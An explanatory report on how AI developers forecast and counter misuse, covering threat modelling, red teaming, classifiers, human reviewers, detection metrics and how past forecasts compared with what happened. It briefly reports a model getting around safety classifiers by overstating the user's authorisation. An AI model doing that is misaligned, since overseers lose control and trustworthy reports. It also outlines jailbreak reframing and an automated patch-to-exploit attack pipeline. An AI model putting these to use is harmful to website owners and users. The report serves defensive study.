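# How well AI developers can anticipate misuse of their models, and what human threat analysts and automated safeguards each contribute

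## What it means to anticipate misuse, and who does the work

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm or break the developer's usage rules. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected 191 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024, including robocalls that impersonated President Biden, apparently to keep people in New Hampshire from voting. Before releasing a new model, the companies behind the best-known models, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), try to predict how people will misuse it. They test for that misuse, automatically block some of it after release, and employ people to investigate what gets through.

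Misuse is hard to anticipate mainly because the models are so general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a system that can write working code can also help create malware. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the U.S. government's AI Safety Institute, adds that customers build models into products and fields that the developer never considered, so nobody can list every use and check each one.

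### Misuse, accidents and models acting on their own

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, sorts AI harms by who, if anyone, intends them. In misuse, the user is the adversary, such as a hacker who gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the model knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. A mistake involves no bad intent, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Marchal and colleagues define misuse in much the same way. They exclude invented facts and biased outputs when no discernible person is behind the harm, but they include attacks on the AI systems themselves.

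A single model can both cooperate with human misuse and work around safeguards itself. Only the first problem concerns misuse, and developers measure the two separately. Anthropic's assessment of its Mythos 5.1 model found that it cooperates with human misuse somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5. It also describes rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers during internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

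Misuse has no sharp boundary. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that their groups of risks overlap, as when a misaligned model recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own parameters. Marchal and colleagues also found plenty of behaviour that was neither overtly malicious nor a clear breach of terms of service, such as political outreach that blurs the line between authenticity and deception. Because the definition of misuse depends partly on the developer's own rules, changing those rules can turn some of this behaviour into misuse.

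### One request, two senders

Much of the difficulty in anticipating misuse comes from dual use. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of language technology researchers, defines dual use as the malicious reuse of technical work developed without harmful intent. AI companies use the term more loosely, for any ability that serves both good and bad ends.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". An engineer might send it to fix security holes before someone breaks in, while an attacker who has stolen a copy of the same code might send it to find a way in. A good answer would be the same for both. In a 2026 post on the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic says that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The request contains neither fact, and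 an attacker can lie about both. An attacker can also, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute notes, ask for separate pieces of code that become malicious only in combination.

A developer can then refuse both senders, help both, or find out more about the person asking, and all three approaches are in use. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse in that field could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate biologists. In cybersecurity, Anthropic lets many low-risk requests through, such as searches for flaws that other tools can already find, but still blocks a large fraction of them as a margin of safety. OpenAI has gone furthest towards checking the person. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes identity and trust checks for applicants to its more permissive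 cyber tools, and approval is not automatic.

### Four things a developer might foresee

Anticipating misuse can mean predicting what kind of misuse will occur, how common it will be, who will do it and how, or how much harm it will cause. These are separate forecasts, and success at one is only weak evidence of success at the others.

Developers usually record the misuses they anticipate in a threat model, which describes who might misuse a system, for what end, by what steps, and with what harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls this a threat profile and wants developers to draw up a list of them before training. For each profile, the developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

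A few informed people can think up kinds of misuse, but estimating how often each kind occurs requires data, and the data are poor even after the event. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no comprehensive, reliable statistics on how often AI-made fake content does harm or how severe the harm is. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases, and victims of fraud are often too embarrassed to report it. The cases that Marchal and colleagues gathered are also a poor guide to frequency, because they come from media reports, which miss covert operations and minor harms. They are more useful for showing who misuses models and how. Most involved easily accessible features and needed minimal technical skill, so a threat model built around highly skilled hackers would have focused on the wrong people.

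Harm is the hardest to estimate, because it has to be compared with the harm that would occur if the model did not exist. Uplift is how much more harm an actor can do with the model than with the tools they already have. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that automates a task that now takes 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can run 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in step with the number of attacks, the model increases harm by 25%. The Institute doubts that the real effect would be this simple, because the extra targets may be harder to break into, or quicker attacks may attract new attackers.

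A developer can correctly predict a type of misuse but misjudge its scale, who is behind it, how much the model helps them, and how much it harms each victim. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that writes fluently in forty languages. Its staff predict romance scams, in which a fraudster courts someone online and then asks for money. They expect lone amateurs to run a few dozen accounts a month. They also expect the model to make these amateurs far more convincing and each victim to lose a lot of money. After release, romance scams do appear, but they come from several thousand accounts, nearly all belonging to two criminal firms that already had good scripts. The firms use the model mostly to save on translators, and the average victim loses about as much as victims did before.

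The staff correctly predicted romance scams, but they misjudged the scale and who would run them. They expected a few dozen accounts, so they hired too few people to read the suspicious chats. They also pictured amateurs and built detection that looks for one odd-looking account at a time, which does little against a firm that spreads its work over thousands of ordinary-looking accounts.

### Foreseeing and doing something about it

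Anticipating misuse protects people only if someone acts on the forecast. In the survey behind *Thorny Roses*, run from April to June 2022, 77% of respondents considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked what they did to prevent misuse of their own work, 31.8% said they took no steps, which was the most common answer. These figures show that people can be concerned about misuse without acting to prevent it, but most respondents were academics, so the survey is weak evidence about a company with an enforcement department.

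Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a case in which predicting a type of misuse led to new safeguards. While testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, staff concluded that it could help people produce and distribute spam. Before launch, they built new detection methods and gave themselves the option of switching the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. Anthropic gives no figure for the spam that followed, so the case does not show whether staff had judged the volume correctly.

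After a misuse occurs, the remedy depends on whether the developer foresaw it. A developer that failed to foresee it needs better threat models or different people writing them, while one that foresaw it and did nothing may need more staff or someone with the authority to delay a launch. Without dated records, outsiders can rarely tell which was the case. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers document their threat profiles and compare past risk assessments with the actual impact of similar models.

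### One model's life, from threat model to account ban

Developers repeat and overlap the stages below, but the order is roughly right for a large company that runs its own model.

Policy staff and subject specialists write the threat models. At Anthropic, a Safeguards team does this, with staff from policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, and outside experts on subjects such as terrorism and child safety. For the most serious dangers, companies also set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have committed to apply stronger safeguards.

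The next step is red teaming, which means testing a system by playing the attacker. People can do this manually or automate it with software or another model. Red teamers may be employees, contractors or officials. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, about its work with two government testing bodies, credits governments with particular expertise in intelligence analysis and threat modelling. Because a real attacker may try much harder than a tester, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences. It also recommends keeping the team separate from the people who built those defences, so that the two groups do not share blind spots.

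In refusal training, the engineers who fine-tune a model teach it to turn down harmful requests. They train it further whenever red teamers find a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to give help it has learned to refuse. A jailbreak is universal if it works across most forbidden requests. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that refusals are often brittle, and a model that declines a request will often comply once someone reframes it.

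After a model is released to the public, classifiers do most of the work of detecting and responding to misuse. A classifier is a model that scores a request, reply or conversation for a defined kind of harm. Machine-learning engineers build and tune it. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each for a different harm, over trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). When a score is high, the system can block the reply or add instructions that steer the model away from harm.

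It can also raise a flag, an automated signal that a conversation or account may involve misuse. Other software raises flags too. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with known illegal material, alongside classifiers and reasoning models.

A reviewer is a person who reads flagged material and decides whether it breaks the rules. At OpenAI, reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems may detect a worrying signal but miss what the user intended. Reviewers can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case for closer study.

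A threat analyst investigates actors and operations across accounts and outside sources. A reviewer judges activity that has already been flagged, while an analyst may start without a flag, from a post on a hacker forum, a tip from another company, or a spike in activity across accounts that look harmless individually. Analysts at Anthropic compare such signs with normal usage and check them against outside threat data, looking for what existing detection systems miss. Anthropic reported in a 2025 account of its safeguards that it had also hired outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. OpenAI, in a threat report quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, says it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". In practice the two jobs overlap, since a good reviewer notices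 patterns and an analyst reads many individual chats.

The last stage is enforcement, in which staff warn the user or ban the account. OpenAI also bans the same person's other accounts, tries to stop them opening new ones, and hears appeals. Ideally, the analysts then share what they learned with the people writing the next threat model.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model without the developer seeing how it is used, so the developer can't carry out most of the later stages. Before release, it can still write threat models, red team, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. After release, it has no traffic to classify or accounts to ban, and users can remove the refusals.

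### Measuring a detector

Four fractions describe how well a classifier or any other detector works. Suppose the invented developer samples 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are scams. Its classifier flags 180 conversations, 81 of them scams and 99 harmless.

| Measure | In words | As a fraction | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The share of all traffic that is misuse before any filter | misuse ÷ all traffic | 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1% |
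| Recall | The share of real misuse that the detector catches | flagged misuse ÷ all misuse | 81 ÷ 100 = 81% |
| Precision | The share of flags that turn out to be real misuse | flagged misuse ÷ all flags | 81 ÷ 180 = 45% |
| False positive rate | The share of harmless traffic that the detector wrongly flags | flagged harmless traffic ÷ all harmless traffic | 99 ÷ 9,900 = 1% |

The 1% false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that gets flagged, not the share of flags that are wrong. Here more than half of the flags are wrong, and with the same classifier that proportion rises as misuse gets rarer. Developers can only estimate recall on live traffic, because its denominator includes misuse that nobody noticed. They can, for example, check a random sample by hand, or plant known attacks and count how many the detector catches. The base rate is just as uncertain, and before launch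 there is no traffic to sample, so any figure for it is a forecast.

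## How past predictions of misuse compare with what happened

Some forecasts of AI misuse are now old enough to check. The broadest early one is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), published in February 2018 by 26 authors, some of them at OpenAI. It describes 19 ways people might use AI to cause harm, including fake videos of politicians and a cleaning robot that carries a bomb to a finance minister. It considers only technology that already existed or looked plausible within five years, by early 2023.

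The authors attached no probabilities to the 19 scenarios and warned that the list was neither definitive nor complete, which makes it hard to score for accuracy. The list can be right about the kinds of misuse that will occur, but it contains no forecast of how common any of them will be, and a scenario that never happens hardly counts against it.

Attackers have usually had to choose between scale and quality. A phishing email written for one victim works better than a mass mailing, but somebody has to research the victim and write it. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to do this work, so that more people could run tailored attacks against more targets, perhaps without speaking the victim's language.

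Eight years later, this prediction looks right. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes how APT42, a hacking group backed by the Iranian government, gave Gemini a target's biography and had it devise a persona the target might respond to. The group also used Gemini to translate into and out of local languages. It is less clear how much Gemini helped. Google's analysts wrote that state-backed hackers were working faster with AI, but that they had not yet seen any of them gain a breakthrough capability.

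The 2018 list also includes copying a company's model by sending it many questions and studying the answers. Google caught one such campaign, which used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The forecast was right about the kind of misuse but a little off on the method. Brundage and colleagues imagined attackers working out a model's parameters, whereas the companies and researchers Google caught wanted its answers to train their own models. Google had seen no government hackers attacking its models directly.

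### Preparing for propaganda

OpenAI acted on its own forecast of misuse when it announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, because of possible malicious uses. It released a version about a twelfth of the size in February 2019, two larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some AI researchers considered the decision to withhold the model a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

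OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) sorted potential misusers by skill into curious or ideological amateurs, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state hackers. They considered the state-level groups most likely to have both means and motive. They also wrote that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting them.

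To see whether people were misusing GPT-2 as feared, Solaiman and colleagues watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and participants showed little understanding of machine learning. Later in the year some forum users discussed spam and phishing, but none posted code. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that low-skilled abusers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought.

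This does not refute the forecast. The monitoring covered public forums, and the groups that worried OpenAI most do not plan their work there. Once anyone could download GPT-2, OpenAI had no way to see what they did with it. The model may also have been too unreliable to be worth misusing, since people still had to supervise it closely to get consistently convincing text.

Researchers at Cornell University showed people news stories that GPT-2 had written, and readers rated the best ones from the two largest versions about as credible as real *New York Times* articles. The researchers had picked the three or four most readable stories out of every 20, so the result shows what a patient propagandist could have done with GPT-2. It doesn't show whether any propagandist would have bothered, which a forecast of misuse has to predict.

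In the GPT-2 report, Solaiman and colleagues correctly predicted that someone would eventually build a public interface for generating text at scale, though they could not say when. They warned that such easy tools let unskilled people do harm. OpenAI itself opened such an interface in June 2020 for its next model, GPT-3.

### What people did with GPT-3

OpenAI's own account, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), gives a clear example of a developer guarding against the wrong kinds of misuse. For GPT-3, the company began with a private beta, reviewed customers' plans, and limited how much text they could generate and how fast. It initially focused its rules and detection systems on the dangers that its own and outside research had predicted, which were misleading political content for GPT-3 and malware for Codex, a model that writes code.

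By March 2022 OpenAI had caught and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Some were generating spam to promote dubious medical products, and others were role-playing racist fantasies. The company's early risk assessments had featured both uses less prominently than influence operations. OpenAI also admits that it was slower to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

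The forecast also shaped the safeguards. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand. OpenAI reasoned that a model would be most useful to propagandists for writing more of them, so it capped the length of GPT-3's outputs. It then ran a pilot study of long-form writing and found that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. The company came to think that short posts, which can amplify misleading content or increase engagement with it, might be the greater risk, but its account includes no data to support this.

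OpenAI reports that the misuse included forms it "didn't anticipate" and forms it had anticipated but hadn't expected to be so common. It does not say which were which. Spam was probably one of the underestimated forms, because the GPT-2 report had already mentioned people who might build spam tools. Racist role-play is harder to foresee from a threat model that starts with an adversary and a target, because the person typing may want only the text, with no campaign to trace and nobody to deceive.

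OpenAI published no counts, which is a serious gap in the account. Spam may have outnumbered propaganda by fifty to one or by two to one, and a careful propagandist is presumably harder to catch than someone selling miracle pills. Still, this is better evidence than most, because a detection system designed to find political misuse kept turning up medical spam, so there is probably a lot of it.

Disinformation remained a major concern. OpenAI helped organise a workshop on it, which led to *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) by Goldstein and colleagues. They expected language models to make propaganda cheaper, bring in new propagandists, improve the messages and allow new tactics, such as chatbots that argue with people one-on-one.

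Three years after the forecast, Google's analysts found propagandists from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia using Gemini for research, translation and writing, which fits the prediction of cheaper propaganda. But the analysts did not see anyone successfully automate a campaign, and they had not found the articles and images from these Gemini sessions in circulation. These findings are weak evidence about whether the predicted newcomers have appeared, because analysts who track known groups mostly learn about those groups.

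### Hacking

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, though 62% of surveyed attendees at Black Hat, a security conference, expected one within a year. The 2018 paper's scenarios included software that finds vulnerabilities by itself, and hacking tools that choose targets, evade detection and react to the victim's actions. Brundage and colleagues thought such tools might eventually outperform human hackers, "though perhaps not for some time".

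Anthropic has published the largest set of cases for checking past predictions of misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators found them. The researchers summarised each account's activity, extracted the attack techniques from the summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, each with an ID number. This gave them 13,873 observations.

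The most common activity was developing malware, a misuse that OpenAI had expected and prepared for with Codex. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude for this. Far fewer, 54 (6.5%), used it during a break-in for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

The study also bears on the 2018 claim that AI would put skilled attacks within reach of unskilled people. Anthropic gave each account a risk score out of 100, which Guru and colleagues break down as up to 35 points for the person's intent, skill and evasiveness, up to 35 for how much the model and its interface could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential consequences. Skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The researchers also saw more low- and mid-skilled users turning to Claude during live operations.

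This partly supports the 2018 claim. The score measures how worrying a case looks, and the researchers warn that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It also doesn't measure uplift, because nobody compared these users with similar hackers who had no access to Claude. Claude itself graded each user's skill from their prompts and tool use.

The account with the highest possible score showed a problem with the catalogue, because it used 30 techniques while several low-risk accounts used more. It belonged to a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which ran an espionage campaign that the company reported in November 2025. The group stood out because its software let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack without waiting for instructions at each step. Claude scanned networks, exploited a flaw in a web server, collected login credentials and used them to move deeper. A person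 directed the final extraction of the data.

ATT&CK, the standard vocabulary for recording attacks, has no ID number for an AI that runs a whole attack, decides in real time where to go next, or acts on those decisions without a human. All 13,873 observations fitted the catalogue because the researchers had extracted them in order to match them to it, so the tally could not include this behaviour, however common it was. The researchers could identify it only by looking at how this group had combined its techniques. Autonomous hacking had been on the 2018 list of predictions, but eight years later ATT&CK still had no entry for it.

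In 2026 the forecast came true in full. On 16 November Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first cyberattack that AI had run from start to finish, with no human involved at any stage of the break-in. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes how the system, which Google's researchers call exploit_agent, works:

1. AI agents continuously compare the code of widely used programs before and after the makers release security fixes.
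2. When a fix appears, the system infers from the change what the flaw was.
3. It writes code that exploits the flaw.
4. It then attacks automatically. Many website owners take a while to install fixes, so a published repair can double as a guide to breaking into the sites that don't have it yet.

Stolen data on the hackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google did not name a group or a state. This is still misuse in the ordinary sense, because people built the system and started it.

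In February, Google's analysts wrote that criminals and state hackers were increasingly interested in AI agents, but that they had not yet seen such capabilities "being used in the wild". (Anthropic had reported GTG-1002 three months earlier, so Google may have meant only the tools on sale in criminal markets.) In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale". By September it had a case, recounted in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, of attackers using AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. The analysts in February did expect more agentic tools to appear, but nothing in their report suggests that they expected a fully automated attack within nine months.

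The 2018 forecast was right about the kind of attack, but the first complete example came more than three years after its five-year window had closed. It is still hard to say how much harm automation adds. Google counted 22 zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the maker knows about them, in August 2026, up from an average of 11 a month earlier in the year and eight a month in 2025. exploit_agent is not evidence that AI caused the increase, because it works from flaws that the maker has already fixed. When the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most were probably AI-generated, and most did not work.

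### Grok and a misuse that everyone saw coming

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would edit photographs of real people to make them appear undressed. On 12 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X, citing reports that people were using Grok to create and share undressed images of people and sexualised images of children. X then announced measures to prevent this, but Ofcom kept the investigation open.

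Few misuses of AI seem to have had as much advance warning as sexual images of real people. In late 2017, Reddit users were already using AI to put other people's faces into pornographic videos, and Brundage and colleagues described both the videos and Reddit's attempts to remove them. They discussed the episode in a section on politics, as an early sign that video might stop being trustworthy evidence. The section does not discuss the humiliation of the people in the videos, which is the harm at issue with Grok. Even so, anyone launching an image editor in 2025 had eight years of examples to learn from.

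Better forecasting would have done little for Grok's victims, because xAI's staff failed to use knowledge that was freely available, whether they predicted the misuse and launched anyway or never considered it.

### Why bans and published cases mislead

All of these comparisons depend on cases that someone detected and chose to report, which can badly distort them. Suppose 1,000 accounts are abusing a model, 900 run by spammers and 100 by spies. The developer catches 60% of the spammers but only 10% of the spies, who are more careful, so it bans 540 spammers and 10 spies. Spies then account for less than 2% of the bans, although they are 10% of the abusers.

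The developer then publishes a threat report with ten case studies, six of them about espionage because it is more interesting than spam. The company's report and ban statistics are both accurate, but someone who reads only the report will think that most misuse is espionage, while someone who sees only the statistics will think that almost none of it is.

Anthropic's 832 accounts were similarly filtered twice. The company first had to catch them, and the researchers then kept only those with enough detail to match to the catalogue. The 67.3% who wrote malware are a share of those accounts, not of all malicious hackers on Claude, let alone all hackers who use AI.

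Changes in detection can also distort trends. Accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% of the sample in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample had about 0.5 of these riskier accounts for every low-risk one in the first half (33.5 ÷ 66.5) and about 1.28 in the second (56.1 ÷ 43.9). If the real mix of users stayed the same, riskier accounts must have become about two and a half times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk ones. That would be a big change for one year, so some of the rise is probably real, but it is possible for a company that was improving its detection of exactly these users.

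Other records of misuse have different gaps. The media-reported cases that Marchal and colleagues collected all predate the agentic attacks, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Google learns about attacks partly from activity on Gemini and partly from victims who call in its incident response team. Some of exploit_agent's language models ran on the hackers' own machines, so no developer could have banned the hackers from using them.

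Forecasts also look more accurate than they are, because developers build detectors for the misuse they expect. When the detectors find some, the forecast appears to have been right. All these problems affect the table below.

| Forecast | What kind of misuse | How common | Who and how | How much harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Right about tailored phishing, automated hacking and model copying | No forecast | Right that AI would replace skilled labour; full automation of hacking came late | No figures to check |
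| Solaiman and colleagues on GPT-2, 2019 | Found talk but no misuse | Unknown after release | Could not observe the state hackers they feared most | Unknown |
| OpenAI on GPT-3, 2020 to 2022 | Expected propaganda; missed or underrated medical spam and racist role-play | Wrong, though OpenAI gives no counts | Wrong to focus on long texts | Not reported |
| Goldstein and colleagues, 2023 | Right that propagandists would use language models | No figures to check | Little evidence on newcomers; no automated campaigns in Google's February 2026 report | No breakthrough by February 2026 |

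Forecasters did best at naming kinds of misuse, but this is also the easiest part to get right because they can list many possibilities without penalty. They did badly on the only clear test of their predictions about the frequency of misuse. Their predictions about harm can hardly be assessed, because neither the forecasts nor the records of what happened include figures.

### Do developers have to learn by deploying?

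OpenAI drew a lesson from GPT-3 that many people in the industry find persuasive. It wrote that deployment had taught it "far more than would have been possible through research alone". Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. People misuse models in ways that developers do not foresee.
2. Only real use reveals those ways.
3. The harm done early on is small and reversible.
4. So developers should release models early, to a limited public at first, and improve the safeguards as they learn.

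OpenAI argues explicitly for the claims about foresight and real use. It mostly implies the claim about early harm, through its plan to learn "at small scale" before launching more widely. The conclusion depends on this claim, because learning from the first round of misuse would be no defence if that misuse were a disaster.

Developers can list most kinds of misuse in advance, but they can't rank them by how common they will be. Published predictions covered spam, malware, tailored phishing, autonomous hacking and fake pornography by the end of 2019, so developers foresee misuse better than the GPT-3 story suggests. They have been much worse at predicting proportions, on which their hiring and choice of detectors depend.

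That revision supports the claim about real use, because a developer can't work out proportions by reasoning alone. But a developer can observe real use before a general launch. OpenAI learned from a pilot study that its length limits were useless, and it describes such pilots as work with a small number of customers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, because a developer's own choice of testers may reveal too narrow a range of uses. A developer can also learn from other companies' releases. By 2025, for example, developers could tell what some users would do with a new image editor from how people had used earlier ones.

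Deploying a model doesn't guarantee that its developer will learn how people misuse it. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model but learned very little about its misuse, because it could not see how people were using it. It learned from GPT-3 because every request passed through its servers, and the company notes that its lessons apply mainly to models offered this way. The case for releasing a model to learn about misuse is much weaker for open-weight models, since the developer takes the risk of release without getting the information that was supposed to justify it.

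The weakest part of the argument is the claim that early harm is small and reversible. Early harm from GPT-3 was probably small because the model was weak by current standards, started with few users, and was typically abused to produce spam. These conditions don't necessarily hold for a 2026 model. Grok's image editing reached the users of a large social network without a private beta to contain the first wave of abuse. A system like exploit_agent can attack many websites as soon as it works, so it can do a lot of damage on its first day of use.

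Closing an account or switching off a feature doesn't undo harm already done, though this is usually what people mean when they call a release reversible. X could restrict Grok, but nobody can recall an image that strangers have already saved. Cutting off access also doesn't recover stolen data, or restore the money and health that someone lost by believing an advertisement for a fake cure.

Developers sometimes cannot withdraw access to a model. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 as a hosted service and planned to release the model's weights, its learned parameters, later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch, while serious research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Students at Brown University built and published a model similar to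 GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy no longer worked as a strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the results.

A defender of the argument can reply that waiting has drawbacks too. If the knowledge will spread regardless, it may be better for a careful company to encounter the misuse first, on servers where it can watch and intervene. This reply is reasonable for spam but weak for misuse where a single success could be catastrophic, because the developer is supposed to learn from its mistakes and even one could be a catastrophe.

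Anthropic's behaviour suggests that it tries to learn about biological and hacking dangers before deploying a model. It launched Fable 5 with a broad block on biology queries. Through Project Glasswing, it also studies the hacking abilities of its most capable model before offering the model to the wider public, so that it can design safeguards before misuse happens. Learning from deployment remains a reasonable policy for a hosted model with a small initial audience and minor misuse such as pill advertisements, as with GPT-3 in 2020, but the strongest models in 2026 fit that description poorly.

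## Threat modelling before release

Developers can list most kinds of misuse in advance but rank them badly, so the useful part of a threat model is the detail about each kind. To write a threat model, a developer names an actor, the actor's goal, and the money, skills, people and equipment the actor already has. The developer then lists every task the actor would have to complete to do harm, marks the tasks that the AI model would make easier, and notes which existing defences would still hinder the actor.

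Most harms require someone to complete every task in a chain, and a model usually helps with only some of them. Perfect instructions, for example, are little use to someone who can't get the materials. The U.S. AI Safety Institute adds that a single ability may need several threat models, because a criminal gang and a government would use a tool that finds software flaws automatically in different ways.

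### A romance scam, step by step

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) give enough detail in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* to fill in a real threat model. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking.

Crime syndicates run companies that persuade victims to put money into fake cryptocurrency investments. These companies have quotas, formal training and HR departments, and one division in Myanmar had about 300 staff. Individual victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The syndicates already have the scam scripts and fake websites that a developer might worry its model would produce, including copies of investment websites that cost little more than $200. They also have purchased identities and workers they control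 through threats of violence.

Gressel and colleagues call the stages of the scam Hook, Line and Sinker. The first two columns of the table below are based on their interviews, and the other two show the kind of judgement a developer would have to make.

| Step | Who does it now | Could a language model do it? | Remaining defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook: message strangers and pick out those with money | Low-level workers | Almost all of it | Spam detection on social media and dating sites |
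| Line: build trust over weeks or months | Low-level workers | Almost all of the text | Few, because the chat has moved to an encrypted app |
| Sinker: persuade the victim to invest, then block withdrawals | Senior operators | Some of the persuasion | Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Launder the money | Managers and specialists | Very little | Police and exchanges |

The developer's own safeguards belong in the last column only if they work. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam conversations through three widely used content filters, including OpenAI's, and the filters flagged none of them. Nearly every message in such a conversation is friendly and harmless by itself.

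Once the chain is complete, the developer can estimate uplift, but two figures from the study could lead to an overestimate. The first is that 87% of staff in the Myanmar division worked on Hook and Line. If a model did all of that work, and the chat workers could all retrain for the other 13%, the same 300 people could handle 1 ÷ 0.13 = 7.7 times as many victims. The second comes from an experiment in which 22 people chatted for a week with two partners, one of them an AI agent, believing that both were human. The agent got 46% of participants to comply with a request, against 18% for the human operators. That is roughly ten people against four, and no participant's savings were at stake.

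The real uplift may be much smaller, as in this hypothetical case. Suppose a division using only human workers brings 100 victims a month to the Sinker stage, where senior operators take money from all of them. With the language models it already uses, it brings 130. A new model would raise this to 250, but the senior operators can handle only 150.

- Compared with human workers, and ignoring the bottleneck, the new model multiplies the harm by 250 ÷ 100 = 2.5.
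- With the bottleneck, the figure falls to 150 ÷ 100 = 1.5.
- The uplift over the tools that the division already has is 150 ÷ 130, or about 1.15.

If only half of all divisions adopt the new model, the average increase is about 8%. A bank that stops the same share of payments in every case reduces the number of victims but leaves these ratios unchanged.

The last comparison is the right one for deciding whether to release a particular model, but it can miss harm that accumulates across releases. Ten successive releases that each increased harm by 15% would together quadruple it, although each developer could truthfully report that its own model had added little. Gressel and colleagues found that syndicates were already using language models, so the baseline for this misuse now includes that use.

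### Will anyone adopt it?

Bad actors may never use a model, even if it would help them. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes three questions for judging whether they are likely to take up a particular misuse. PPOu stands for plausibility, performance and observed use.

Plausibility means the model can do the task at all, even once. Testers can demonstrate an ability but can't easily rule one out, because a better prompt or an added tool may reveal something they missed. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, which counts a model as capable if it is close enough that later improvements could enable it to do the task.

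Performance covers how well, how reliably and how cheaply the model does the task compared with the alternatives. It is easy to leave out this comparison. In a 2023 exercise, MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The result attracted policymakers' attention, but the exercise did not compare the chatbot with other tools, such as Google. Later studies that did measure how much models help beyond existing tools had less clear results.

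Observed use is what people do with the model. Goldstein and Sastry break it down into the specific application, the actor and the frequency. Analysts often get these wrong because they assume that adversaries will behave as the analysts would, a bias known as mirroring. In the 1980s, U.S. government analysts worried that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviets would break into American networks. Instead, the threat came from criminals who used encryption to hide what they were doing.

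The romance scam passes all three tests, and the interviews provide the evidence for the third. For most new abilities, a developer has no such evidence before release and has to rely on evidence from older models. The framework also can't help with a misuse nobody has thought of, since someone has to name the misuse before applying the tests.

### The American guidelines and their critics

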